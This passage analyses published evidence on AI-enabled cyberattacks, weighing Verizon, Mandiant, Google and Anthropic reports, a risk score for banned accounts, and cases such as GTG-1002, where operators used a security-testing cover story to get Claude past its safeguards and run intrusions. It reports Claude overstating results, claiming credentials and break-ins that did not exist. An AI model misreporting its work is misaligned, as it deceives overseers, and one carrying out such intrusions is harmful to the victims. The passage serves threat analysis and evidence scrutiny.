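The phishing result is more informative. A year earlier, Verizon found that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled, yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed for several years. Verizon suggests AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. This is plausible, but phishing's share of breaches doesn't measure how often it succeeds. If AI made phishing and exploitation more effective by the same proportion, both would cause more breaches, but phishing's share would stay the same.

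The other firms' data are inconclusive. Email phishing's share fell by more than half in Mandiant's cases, while phishing's share more than doubled in Sophos's. If AI had caused a large, general rise in successful phishing against companies, both shares would probably have risen. Verizon notes that AI may have helped with fraud against private individuals, which its report doesn't cover.

Verizon also tested whether attackers were using AI for unusual techniques. MITRE, the organisation behind ATT&CK, lists known malicious programs and the techniques each one uses. Verizon counted how many of these programs already used each technique that a banned user had sought help with. The median was 55 programs. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by at most one known program, such as tampering with the firmware that starts a computer. Users commonly sought help with basic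 jobs such as disguising files and removing traces.

Verizon concludes from this that AI's main effect so far is to automate and scale techniques that defenders "already know how to detect". The data support the claim about automation and scale better than the claim about detection, because defenders may know a technique well and still miss a new program that uses it. In Sophos's STAC6994 case, agents repackaged published techniques until the results got past protection software at least some of the time, yet nearly all of that work would count as familiar under Verizon's test.

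The test also can't detect techniques that aren't in ATT&CK. Verizon acknowledges this and says that "rare" here means uncommon within the catalogue. Still, the finding that banned users mostly wanted help with established techniques is a useful check on bolder claims. One appears in an appendix to Verizon's own report, where the US Secret Service writes that agentic AI "doesn't just scale up old tricks, it invents new ones".

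### How an account becomes a list of techniques

The June study by Guru and colleagues adds about a month of data, bringing the total to 832 accounts. It treats each account as one actor, although one person can open several accounts and a group can share one. The researchers matched the techniques in their summary of each account to version 18 of ATT&CK and recorded 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account. The observations cover 482 techniques and sub-techniques across all 14 tactics.

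Verizon explains that the data include both users who had Claude write code for a technique and users who had Claude carry it out. Suppose the group attacking the imaginary pump manufacturer asks for a script that collects documents from a computer. The account could receive T1005, the number for taking data from a local system, even if nobody runs the script. It would receive the same number if an agent collected the documents from the manufacturer's file server. T1005 appears in 55.9% of the accounts, about 465 of them, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic confirmed 465 thefts.

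Most of the accounts were preparing for attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 560 of them (67%) used Claude to develop malware, while 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, data theft and "impact" (such as destroying or encrypting data) together made up 8.7% of all observations.

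Anthropic also found that the least skilled users sought help with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20. It takes the small gap as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That may be true, but asking for help with a technique is easier than using it against a company. Beginners may also need help with things that experts do alone, which would narrow the gap even if the beginners' attacks usually failed.

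### A risk score that adds instead of multiplying

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It has three parts:

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, outside intelligence about the user, attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's ability to enable the harm, and access through an agentic coding tool or directly from a program |
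| Impact | 0–30 | Ratings from safety classifiers, and investigators' assessment of actual or possible consequences |

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them should fail, but Guru and colleagues add them. Suppose a user who clearly intends harm gets Claude to write working ransomware, but Anthropic finds no victim. The user might get 28 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. Multiplying these would give zero, as if the user were harmless, whereas adding them gives 58, so the account still stands out while there is time to act.

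In another example from the researchers, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit. Multiplication would again give zero because the beginner has no malicious intent, even though the exploit is dangerous.

The drawback of adding the three scores is that very different users can get the same total. A clumsy attacker who had already harmed a company might get 15 for threat, 20 for vulnerability and 23 for impact, which also makes 58. The researchers say the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

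Lateral movement was the strongest sign of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues conclude that moving from preparing an attack to working inside a live network is an important sign of risk. That is plausible, but the scoring may have produced part of the result. They say that lateral movement, credential dumping (extracting stored passwords) and web shells (hidden programs for controlling a server) carry the highest risk weight, so accounts that use them should score higher.

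The researchers checked for a similar problem with technical skill, which Claude graded from users' prompts and use of tools. When they removed skill from the score, the ranking of the accounts hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on Claude's judgement of who is skilled, but this check can't settle the question about lateral movement.

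### From 33% to 56% in six months

In the study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues believe this suggests that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily.

Most of these accounts were probably rated medium, not high. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793 users in Verizon's report above medium, and the June study covers nearly the same people. The rise therefore seems to consist mainly of accounts that would once have scored low and now score medium. Its size also depends on where Anthropic set the cut-off, because when about half the accounts lie on each side, a small general increase in scores can move many of them above it.

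The techniques themselves changed much less than the ratings. The median account used 16 in both halves of the year, and the researchers describe the low share of late-stage activity as stable. They do report some movement towards work inside networks:

- Account discovery, which means finding out what user accounts exist on a system, rose 8.9%.
- Automated data theft rose 6.2%.
- Capability development, which includes writing malware, fell 12%.
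- Phishing fell 8.6%.

These changes fit the researchers' interpretation but look too small to explain the whole jump. Users may have applied the same techniques in more dangerous ways, for example by having Claude run code that it would previously only have written. That change would not affect a count of techniques, but it might raise the risk score.

The researchers acknowledge that Anthropic may also have become better at finding serious attackers. Better detection could raise the scores by catching more dangerous users and by collecting more evidence about each one. Selecting accounts with plenty of detail could also raise the scores. An agent that works for hours leaves a much longer record than a user who asks two questions, so agent users may be overrepresented. Four in five accounts in the sample had misused Claude Code.

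The study lists growth in the number of attackers using AI among its main findings. A rising share of risky accounts can't establish this, because the accounts are a selected subset of those Anthropic banned, and attackers who switched to another company's model would disappear from the data.

### The same techniques in Mandiant's cases

Mandiant also records attackers' techniques by ATT&CK number, so its 2025 investigations can be compared with Anthropic's accounts. The table uses the figures that Kutscher and Guru and colleagues report for six techniques:

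| Technique | Share of Mandiant's cases | Share of banned Claude accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Remote services (T1021) | 30.6% | under 1.5% |
| Obfuscated files or information (T1027) | 27.2% | 64.7% |
| Impairing defences (T1562) | 16.5% | 54.9% |
| Data from the local system (T1005) | 11.2% | 55.9% |
| Process injection (T1055) | 1.0% | 30.3% |
| Capability development (T1587) | 0.5% | 69% |

Obfuscation means disguising code or files so security software doesn't recognise them, and process injection means running malicious code inside a legitimate program. The figure for remote services comes from the researchers' statement that fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for them.

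Capability development has the largest gap, which is also the easiest to explain. Attackers write their malware before they approach a victim, on machines that responders don't normally examine. Mandiant's detailed list of capability development includes only code-signing and other digital certificates. It omits malware development, even though Mandiant's investigators encountered 126 new malware families that year. The 0.5% reflects what investigators can find at a victim, so it would be about as low even if attackers had written all of that malware with AI.

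The other rows are harder to interpret because responders count cases while Anthropic counts accounts, and one account may relate to no intrusions, one or many. Suppose a programmer uses Claude to write a disguised program and sells it to 50 criminals, who each use it to break into one company. Anthropic could record one account with both capability development and obfuscation, while responders could record 50 cases with obfuscation and none with capability development.

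By contrast, if 50 amateurs write disguised malware with Claude and never deploy it, Anthropic could record 50 accounts while responders record no cases. Readers therefore can't use the 64.7% to estimate how much of the disguised malware in Mandiant's cases came from a model. Dividing it by Mandiant's 27.2% wouldn't give a meaningful number either.

**The comparison is most useful for remote services, which are more than 20 times as common in Mandiant's cases as in Anthropic's.** Anthropic's researchers might have assigned technique numbers more generously than Mandiant's investigators. For example, a script that could disable security software gets a number even if nobody runs it. But that wouldn't explain this difference, because it should make all of Anthropic's percentages higher. Attackers often log in to other machines on a victim's network, but the banned users seldom had Claude help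 them do it.

One likely reason is that the attackers didn't need help. An intruder who has the clerk's password can log in through Windows' own remote desktop program. Disguising a malicious program takes more skill and time, so a model is more useful for that.

Another possible reason is that most of the account holders never reached a victim's network. The 11 or fewer who used Claude for remote services are about 1% of all 832, but if only 80 reached a network, they could be as many as 14% of that group. Anthropic doesn't know what happened after many of these conversations, so AI use may be much more common among attackers who got in than the table suggests.

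The small number also limits what Anthropic can conclude about remote services. Guru and colleagues report that the technique was three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample, but at most 11 accounts used it. Of the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, at least 43 must have used some other method, such as exploiting a flaw in a neighbouring machine.

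Given these limits, the comparison supports the view that attackers in 2025 used models mainly to prepare. Mandiant, using different evidence, concluded much the same: attackers relied on AI especially in the early phases. The agreement matters because each company can see activity that the other tends to miss. Anthropic would have been well placed to see Claude logging in to one machine after another, and it found few accounts using Claude that way.

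For a more direct test, Anthropic could compare the code Claude wrote for banned users with the malware that responders recovered from victims. Each match would connect an account to a case, and the number of matches would be a minimum for how often AI-written code reached a real network. The count would miss attackers who rewrote their code or used other models.

Even an accurate count of techniques would be a poor measure of how much damage AI did. GTG-1002, the espionage group that had Claude do most of its work, received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

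## Anthropic's GTG-1002 report: an intrusion known mainly from the provider

Almost everything publicly known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. The company named no victims and published no technical traces that outsiders could check.

### The campaign as Anthropic describes it

Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at up to four. Some early coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*,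 for example, opens by claiming that the group breached at least 30 organisations. Because Anthropic cut the campaign short, four out of 30 is not a reliable estimate of how many networks the group could have entered with more time.

Before the attacks, people built a framework around Claude Code. It divided each intrusion into small tasks, gave them to several instances of Claude and kept track of the results. It also connected Claude to ordinary open-source security tools. According to Anthropic, an intrusion then went through six stages:

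1. People chose the target and gave Claude the cover story about security testing.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems and looked for weak points, often at several organisations at once.
3. Claude found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and tested whether it would work. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude collected credentials inside the network and worked out which systems each one opened. People authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.
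5. Claude searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. A person made the final decision on what to take.
6. Claude kept written records throughout, so that the work could resume after a break or pass to another operator.

Claude often overstated its results. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported getting into an internal system when it had not, so people had to check its work.

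In June 2026, Guru and colleagues added some detail about one victim. Claude got in through a public web server, used credentials it found to move around the victim's cloud systems, and packaged tens of thousands of internal records. A person directed the final download. In Anthropic's November example of a database theft, however, Claude downloaded the data on its own before a person reviewed the results. The two accounts may concern different victims or different stages of copying, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

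### What the 80–90% measures

Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work is the best-known figure from the case. Anthropic applies it to "tactical" work, such as scanning and testing credentials, in the full report, but to the whole campaign in its shorter summary. It bases the estimate on the volume, pace and pattern of requests, but doesn't say whether the percentage is of requests, hours or tasks.

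The times given in the full report's two worked examples allow a rough check of Anthropic's estimate. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to 10 minutes on review. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. People accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the time, which is broadly consistent with Anthropic's estimate or suggests an even smaller human share.

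This calculation leaves out building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part of the system and required intensive human work. Suppose people spent 400 hours building it, and the intrusions then took 900 hours of Claude's time and 100 hours of people's. Claude would have done 90% of the work during the intrusions but only 64% overall. If later campaigns reused the framework, Claude's overall share would rise with each one.

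Anthropic estimates that people intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign, and at each of these someone could have stopped it. Counting those decisions gives a different picture of the human role than the percentage does. Klein also estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. That is a more useful measure of what the attackers gained than the percentage, but it too comes from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can check it.

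Anthropic first wrote in the report's summary that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at its peak. The day after publication, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for a person typing each request, and Anthropic treats the pace as proof that the model was working autonomously, but ordinary scripts are fast too. To show that Claude was choosing the steps, Anthropic would need to publish some of the exchanges in which the result of one command led to the next.

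### Which claims a provider can support

The claims in the case depend on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence Anthropic could have | How well it can know |
|---|---|---|
| Claude scanned systems, wrote exploit code and tested credentials | Prompts, replies, commands and their output | Directly |
| People approved the main steps | Operators' messages to Claude | Directly, except for decisions made elsewhere |
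| The attackers got into a handful of networks | Command output and anything victims reported back | Partly |
| The attackers stole sensitive data | Files and search results that passed through Claude | Partly |
| The group handed its access to other teams | Evidence that Anthropic doesn't describe | By inference |
| The Chinese state sponsored the group | Infrastructure, behaviour, working hours and choice of targets | By inference |

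Claude's false claims are a problem for Anthropic's evidence as well as for the attackers, because an investigator who read only Claude's summaries would count intrusions that never happened. Command output is better evidence because it would normally show that a login had failed, but even a successful login may lead to a decoy. Anthropic says its investigation validated the successful intrusions but doesn't explain how. The affected organisations could check their own logs, but Anthropic hasn't published any findings from them.

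Anthropic also goes beyond its evidence when it suggests that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across the most advanced models, because it sees only how people use Claude.

Klein told CyberScoop that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that the targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Those hours would fit a private contractor as well as a state agency. Klein said he had further evidence that he couldn't disclose. China's foreign ministry replied that Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

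Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely monitored American model when they could run one of their own. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington. This explanation is less necessary given later cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, in which a suspected Russian state group and a Chinese-speaking espionage group also used Claude despite the risk of detection. Attackers may simply choose the model that works best.

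### The dispute over the missing evidence

Security researchers objected mainly that they couldn't use or test Anthropic's report, because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces that defenders search for in their own logs, such as attackers' internet addresses or the fingerprints of their files. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne argues in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that, without them, organisations couldn't tell whether they too had been victims. By contrast, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese state espionage.

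Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others it had information-sharing agreements with, but didn't want to release them publicly. This helps defenders who receive the indicators, but everyone else has to rely on Anthropic's account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic didn't answer its requests for technical information.

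Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the attackers had used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. He expected the practical effect on defence to be close to zero. Anthropic likewise reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Beaumont's point is a good reason to doubt that defenders need new detection rules, but it has little bearing on whether Claude ran the tools. An existing rule also may not help if an agent can finish its attack in a few hours and the security team takes a day to read the alert.

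Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to step in and where the model had failed. Answers would test the claim about autonomy better than indicators of compromise could. An IP address, for example, might confirm that someone broke into a company, but it couldn't show whether Claude or a person chose the commands. To judge that, outsiders would need samples of the prompts, output and failures, which Anthropic did not publish.

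The lack of named victims is less unusual, since response firms also protect their clients' identities. Mandiant didn't name the victim in its UNC1069 investigation, but it did describe the malware, which gave other researchers something to examine.

Anthropic has since been more open. Its September 2026 report lists indicators of compromise for several new cases, in some cases including the internet addresses attackers used. Defenders can look for those addresses in their logs whether or not they accept Anthropic's view of how autonomous the attacks were.

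### Commercial interests

Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the November report "marketing guff" in a post quoted by BleepingComputer. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contains similar criticism, including a charge of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun then worked at Meta, a competitor of Anthropic.

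A provider can benefit from reporting a frightening misuse of its model. An account of a model doing the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers" advertises the model to customers who want programming done. The provider can also present its detection of the attack as proof that its safeguards work. Anthropic used the case to argue that defenders should adopt AI, saying that its own investigators had relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data.

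Providers also have reasons to stay quiet. Anthropic had to admit that attackers used a cover story to get past Claude's safeguards and then used Claude to steal data from organisations. Customers may reasonably worry about a product that has been used this way, and a provider that finds such a case can often keep it private because only the provider has the logs. Providers could therefore have a commercial interest both in making the cases they publish sound more dramatic and in keeping others private.

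These incentives cast more doubt on the 80–90% estimate than on the existence of the campaign. Inventing the intrusions would be risky for Anthropic, because it reported them to authorities and affected organisations that could contradict it. Choosing a flattering way to calculate Claude's share of the work, or calling the case the first of its kind, carries much less risk.

### Later confirmation

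As of October 2026, no victim seems to have come forward, and no government or response firm seems to have published its own findings about the campaign. Several official documents mention it, but they appear to rely on Anthropic's account.

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic on 26 November to request testimony, and introduced the facts of the case with "According to Anthropic's November 2025 report". The committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) describes the operation in its headline as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", a more modest label than Anthropic's. Anthropic's Logan Graham appears in the record of the 17 December hearing, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), but testimony from Anthropic is still evidence from the provider.

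MITRE has added the case to its catalogue as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* and attributes it to a "likely China nexus" group. The entry lists seven activities for which the group used Claude Code, from reconnaissance to exfiltration, in the same words and order as Anthropic's report. MITRE probably took the list from that report, in which case it does not independently support Anthropic's account.

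The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against Anthropic's account. There were perhaps four victims, all companies or agencies with reasons for secrecy, and they would probably have stayed silent even if every claim were true. A victim's investigator might also have found what looked like an ordinary intrusion with open-source tools and never connected it to Claude.

One of Anthropic's later cases has more outside support. GTG-20006, a suspected Russian group described in the September 2026 report, compromised companies that run hotel WiFi and used their systems to deliver malware to guests. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described the same method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's research supports Anthropic's account of the method, but not necessarily of what Claude did.

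### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic had reported another agent-run operation in August 2025, three months before its GTG-1002 report. The August report describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code in a data-theft and extortion campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

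The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions that included preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude scanned for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal get into networks, extracted credentials and organised the stolen data. It then analysed victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note tailored to each victim. The demands generally ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files but didn't encrypt them.

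The two cases involved similar methods, but GTG-2002 was a criminal directing attacks for money, while GTG-1002 was an organised group with a purpose-built framework, whose operators mostly reviewed and approved its work. An extortion victim receives a ransom note, so it knows about the attack even if its logs are poor, but an espionage victim may never find out unless someone such as Anthropic tells it.

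Anthropic described GTG-2002 differently once it had a more autonomous case to compare it with. In August, Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic wrote that humans in GTG-2002 had "remained very much in the loop". These descriptions can both be true if Claude took part in every stage while a person directed it, but a reader who saw only the first could easily have thought the intrusion was fully autonomous. The number of decisions people made in each attack would allow a better comparison, but Anthropic gives that number only for GTG-1002.

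### Assistance is still the usual case

In most of the misuse that AI providers reported in 2025, the models assisted people. Besides the extortion case, Anthropic's August report had nine case studies, including a seller of AI-written ransomware, a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and the North Korean job applicants. In most of these, Claude helped people write, program or analyse data and did not break into networks itself.

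OpenAI similarly concluded in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Its cases from 2025 and 2026 include phishing, fake CVs and influence operations that people used a model to plan, write or code.

OpenAI's conclusion is compatible with GTG-1002. An attacker can gain a new ability either by learning a technique that nobody had before or by becoming able to do alone what used to take a team. GTG-1002's reliance on open-source tools fits OpenAI's finding about techniques. Klein's estimate that the work would have taken about ten people is about the second kind of ability. A group that can run ten times as many intrusions with the same staff is more dangerous even if each intrusion uses familiar techniques.

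Cases run by AI agents became more prominent in Anthropic's reporting during 2026. Anthropic says that in most of the cyber operations in its September report, AI executed or orchestrated attacks directly. In one, a lone French-speaking activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, including political parties, media and their software suppliers. In another, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group extracted more than 2,100 sets of cloud login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

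Anthropic still says that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. But the activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the Chinese-speaking espionage group used it to find more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. Although exploiting software flaws is an old technique, many attackers previously couldn't find unknown ones. OpenAI's 2025 finding may therefore be less true of the attackers Anthropic found in 2026.

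Anthropic selected unusual cases for the report, so what is true of most of them isn't necessarily true of most misuse. Its study of banned accounts gives a better idea of what was common up to March 2026, and few of those accounts used Claude for lateral movement. Agent-run attacks may have become more common since then, and responders recorded several themselves later in the year, but Anthropic hasn't published a comparable count for the months after March.

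### Thirty techniques and one agent

GTG-1002 used 30 ATT&CK techniques, compared with a median of 16 in Anthropic's study of banned accounts, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles. Across the whole sample, Guru and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.27) between the number of techniques and the risk score.

A list of techniques records that an attacker used each one at least once, but not the order, the speed, the number of victims or who chose each step. Suppose one Claude user asks for 30 scripts over six months, each for a different technique, and never runs them. Another gives an agent the name of a pump manufacturer, and the agent works through the same 30 techniques in an afternoon, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Both users have a count of 30, and the second user's count would stay at 30 even after attacks on 29 more companies in the same way.

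A responder working for one of GTG-1002's victims might well list fewer than 30 techniques, because the list would include only those that left traces on that victim's systems.

Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score because of how it linked techniques together. This is plausible, but the score isn't independent evidence, because it partly reflects the judgement of Anthropic's investigators, who already knew the case well.

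To distinguish the two users, an investigator would need to record when each step happened, whether a person or an agent chose it, and whether anyone approved it, because technique numbers don't include these details. MITRE's entry on GTG-1002 explains the role of the Claude Code agents in its written description, so anyone who counts only the technique numbers will miss it.

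## Google's AI threat reports: one company with both kinds of evidence

Google can study attackers through both Gemini's logs and Mandiant's investigations, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) combines the two. The May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* lists its sources as Mandiant's response cases, Gemini and the group's own research. Anthropic and Sophos give very different impressions of AI's role in attacks, possibly because their customers, methods or products differ. Those differences matter less in Google's reports, because one company assesses the logs and the casework together.

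The test is imperfect, partly because Google has logs only for its own models. If Mandiant investigates an intrusion run with Claude, Google has the victim's records but no transcript. Even with both kinds of evidence about the same attackers, a question may remain unanswered, as with the unconfirmed deepfake in the UNC1069 case.

### From "productivity gains" to "autonomous attacks"

In January 2025, GTIG published an analysis of attackers' misuse of generative AI. At that time it saw mostly productivity gains, with attackers doing familiar work faster.

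On 5 November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond using AI "just for productivity gains" and were deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware in active operations. Google's other summaries were more cautious. The group's head, Sandra Joyce, wrote in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware, and a post on Google's company blog also said "experimenting". The cautious version fits Mandiant's 2025 casework better, because QUIETVAULT was the only named example there of attackers using AI inside a victim's systems.

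The next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 12 February, returned to productivity gains and called its examples "early indicators and offensive proofs of concept". In March, Kutscher said Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a move by attackers towards the "industrial-scale application of generative models". One of its main examples was an attack that probably failed. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that criminals used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw with no patch available, in the first confirmed case of this kind. The Python exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system administration tool. The criminals planned to use it against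 many targets, but their own errors probably interfered, and Google reported the flaw to the vendor. The case is good evidence that a model can help with a difficult task, but a single exploit can't show that attackers use AI on an industrial scale.

The edition of 8 September, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy*, focused on agents but said that Google hadn't yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, made a broader claim about AI use in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, but it was an assumption rather than a count.

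Google made its boldest statement with the 16 November edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Google's short post announcing the edition, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, also promotes the company's AI defence product. Hultquist was more measured in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, saying that attackers mostly still went after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale".

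None of these summary judgements includes the share of intrusions that involved AI, so readers can't tell how much of the change in wording reflects a change in attacks and how much reflects Google looking in new places. The individual cases are more useful.

### What attackers gave away to Gemini

Google can sometimes find technical details of an attacker's operation in Gemini's logs. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes an Iranian group, MUDDYCOAST, whose members posed as university students to get help with malware. They asked Gemini about a script that contained their encryption keys and the addresses of their command-and-control servers, and this information helped Google disrupt the campaign. An incident responder might have had to investigate several victims over months to collect the same information.

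Google can also find signs of a breach in the logs. A suspected Chinese attacker revealed that they had stolen access tokens for servers on Amazon's cloud and asked Gemini how to exploit temporary credentials. Google could infer that someone had probably lost control of an account. An investigator would need Amazon's records or the victim's to learn what the attacker did with it.

Other logs show only what attackers hoped to do. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, which covers the September report, describes a Chinese espionage group that used Gemini to design an automated attack framework. The framework was meant to observe a target, reason about what to do next and act. The group only got as far as trying to build it, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

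A second Chinese group used a program called CC Switch to send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's programming agent Codex. The group asked the models for exploit scripts, phishing messages and help with errors. Google could log only the requests that went to Gemini.

Google can also recognise its models' work by SynthID, a hidden watermark that its image generators embed in pictures. Help Net Security's article on the November report, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, describes attacks on cryptocurrency organisations by MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a suspected North Korean group. The attackers posed as recruiters, and SynthID watermarks confirmed that AI had generated their profile photos. An investigator can check a photo for the watermark without knowing which account produced it, but responders have no equivalent test for most phishing emails.

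In the same intrusions, the attackers also used an AI product in a way that didn't need a model. Once inside, they changed a Claude Code settings file so that opening the program downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME, regardless of what the victim then asked Claude to do.

### The six-hour credential campaign

Mandiant's best case in the September report comes from the second quarter of 2026. An attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to attack others:

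1. The attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. Text files served as playbooks for the different parts of the job.
2. The chatbot helped plan and build a framework of several agents, which ran on the victim's cloud systems.
3. The agents scanned for vulnerabilities and collected credentials. When something went wrong, they tried to fix it themselves, and they switched between internet addresses to keep going.
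4. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

All this took less than six hours, including planning and building the framework. That doesn't count the first break-in, which SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) places before the attacker assembled the agents. ITPro writes that the attackers also used agents to compromise the cloud systems, but most accounts of the case don't support that. The campaign's speed therefore doesn't show how quickly an agent can break into a company.

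An ordinary script could steal credentials this quickly. Even 2,000 in six hours would be only one every 11 seconds. The AI probably mattered more for writing the software and keeping it running, because those jobs usually need a programmer. An attacker who can get a new tool and a list of stolen passwords within hours can build a different tool for each campaign.

Mandiant could investigate this because the attacker ran the framework on a client's systems. In Sophos's STAC6994 case, too, the attacker's AI laboratory was on a device inside a customer's network. If the attacker had rented a server instead, the third parties might have seen only scans and requests. They were already at a disadvantage because the traffic came from a legitimate organisation's internet addresses.

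Agents ran this operation, although Google doesn't appear to have shown that it was fully autonomous. GTIG says the agents managed the scanning, troubleshooting and address changes without manual intervention. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* says this of every stage, which goes beyond GTIG's wording. The attacker could still have redirected the agents or decided which credentials to keep.

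### The Recon server

GTIG found evidence of a second credential operation on an exposed command-and-control server run by the attackers. The server held a framework called Recon, with files of instructions and background knowledge for agents, including one named "agentic_vuln_research.md". It also had a folder for OpenClaw, the agent that Sophos's red team used in its test.

Soon after GTIG detected the server, the exposed folder became a working dashboard that the attackers could use to sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. GTIG could therefore watch the operation develop, whereas incident responders usually arrive after an operation is over.

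The dashboard is strong evidence that the operators had a large stock of credentials, but weaker evidence of how they got them. GTIG says that agents of this kind can research flaws, scan servers and run exploits, but the dashboard's count doesn't show how many credentials the agents stole and how many the operators bought or collected in other ways. The count also doesn't show the number of victims, because a single company can have hundreds of keys.

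### exploit_agent

The central finding of the November report also came from an attacker's machine. GTIG found a framework called exploit_agent on an exposed staging server, where the operator prepared tools. The operator had connected the framework to several models, some commercial and some running locally.

exploit_agent works on n-days, flaws for which a patch already exists. Suppose the imaginary pump manufacturer's website runs on a popular web application. The application's developers release a patch on Monday, and the manufacturer plans to install it on Friday. exploit_agent does the following in between:

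1. It compares the application's code before and after the patch.
2. It analyses the changes to work out what flaw the developers fixed.
3. It writes an exploit for websites that still have the old version.
4. It launches the exploit without waiting for anyone's approval.

This is easier than finding a zero-day because the patch shows where to look. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports GTIG's explanation that a model can focus on a limited set of material, such as the code before and after the patch, the release notes and any published research. For a zero-day, it would have to search much more widely.

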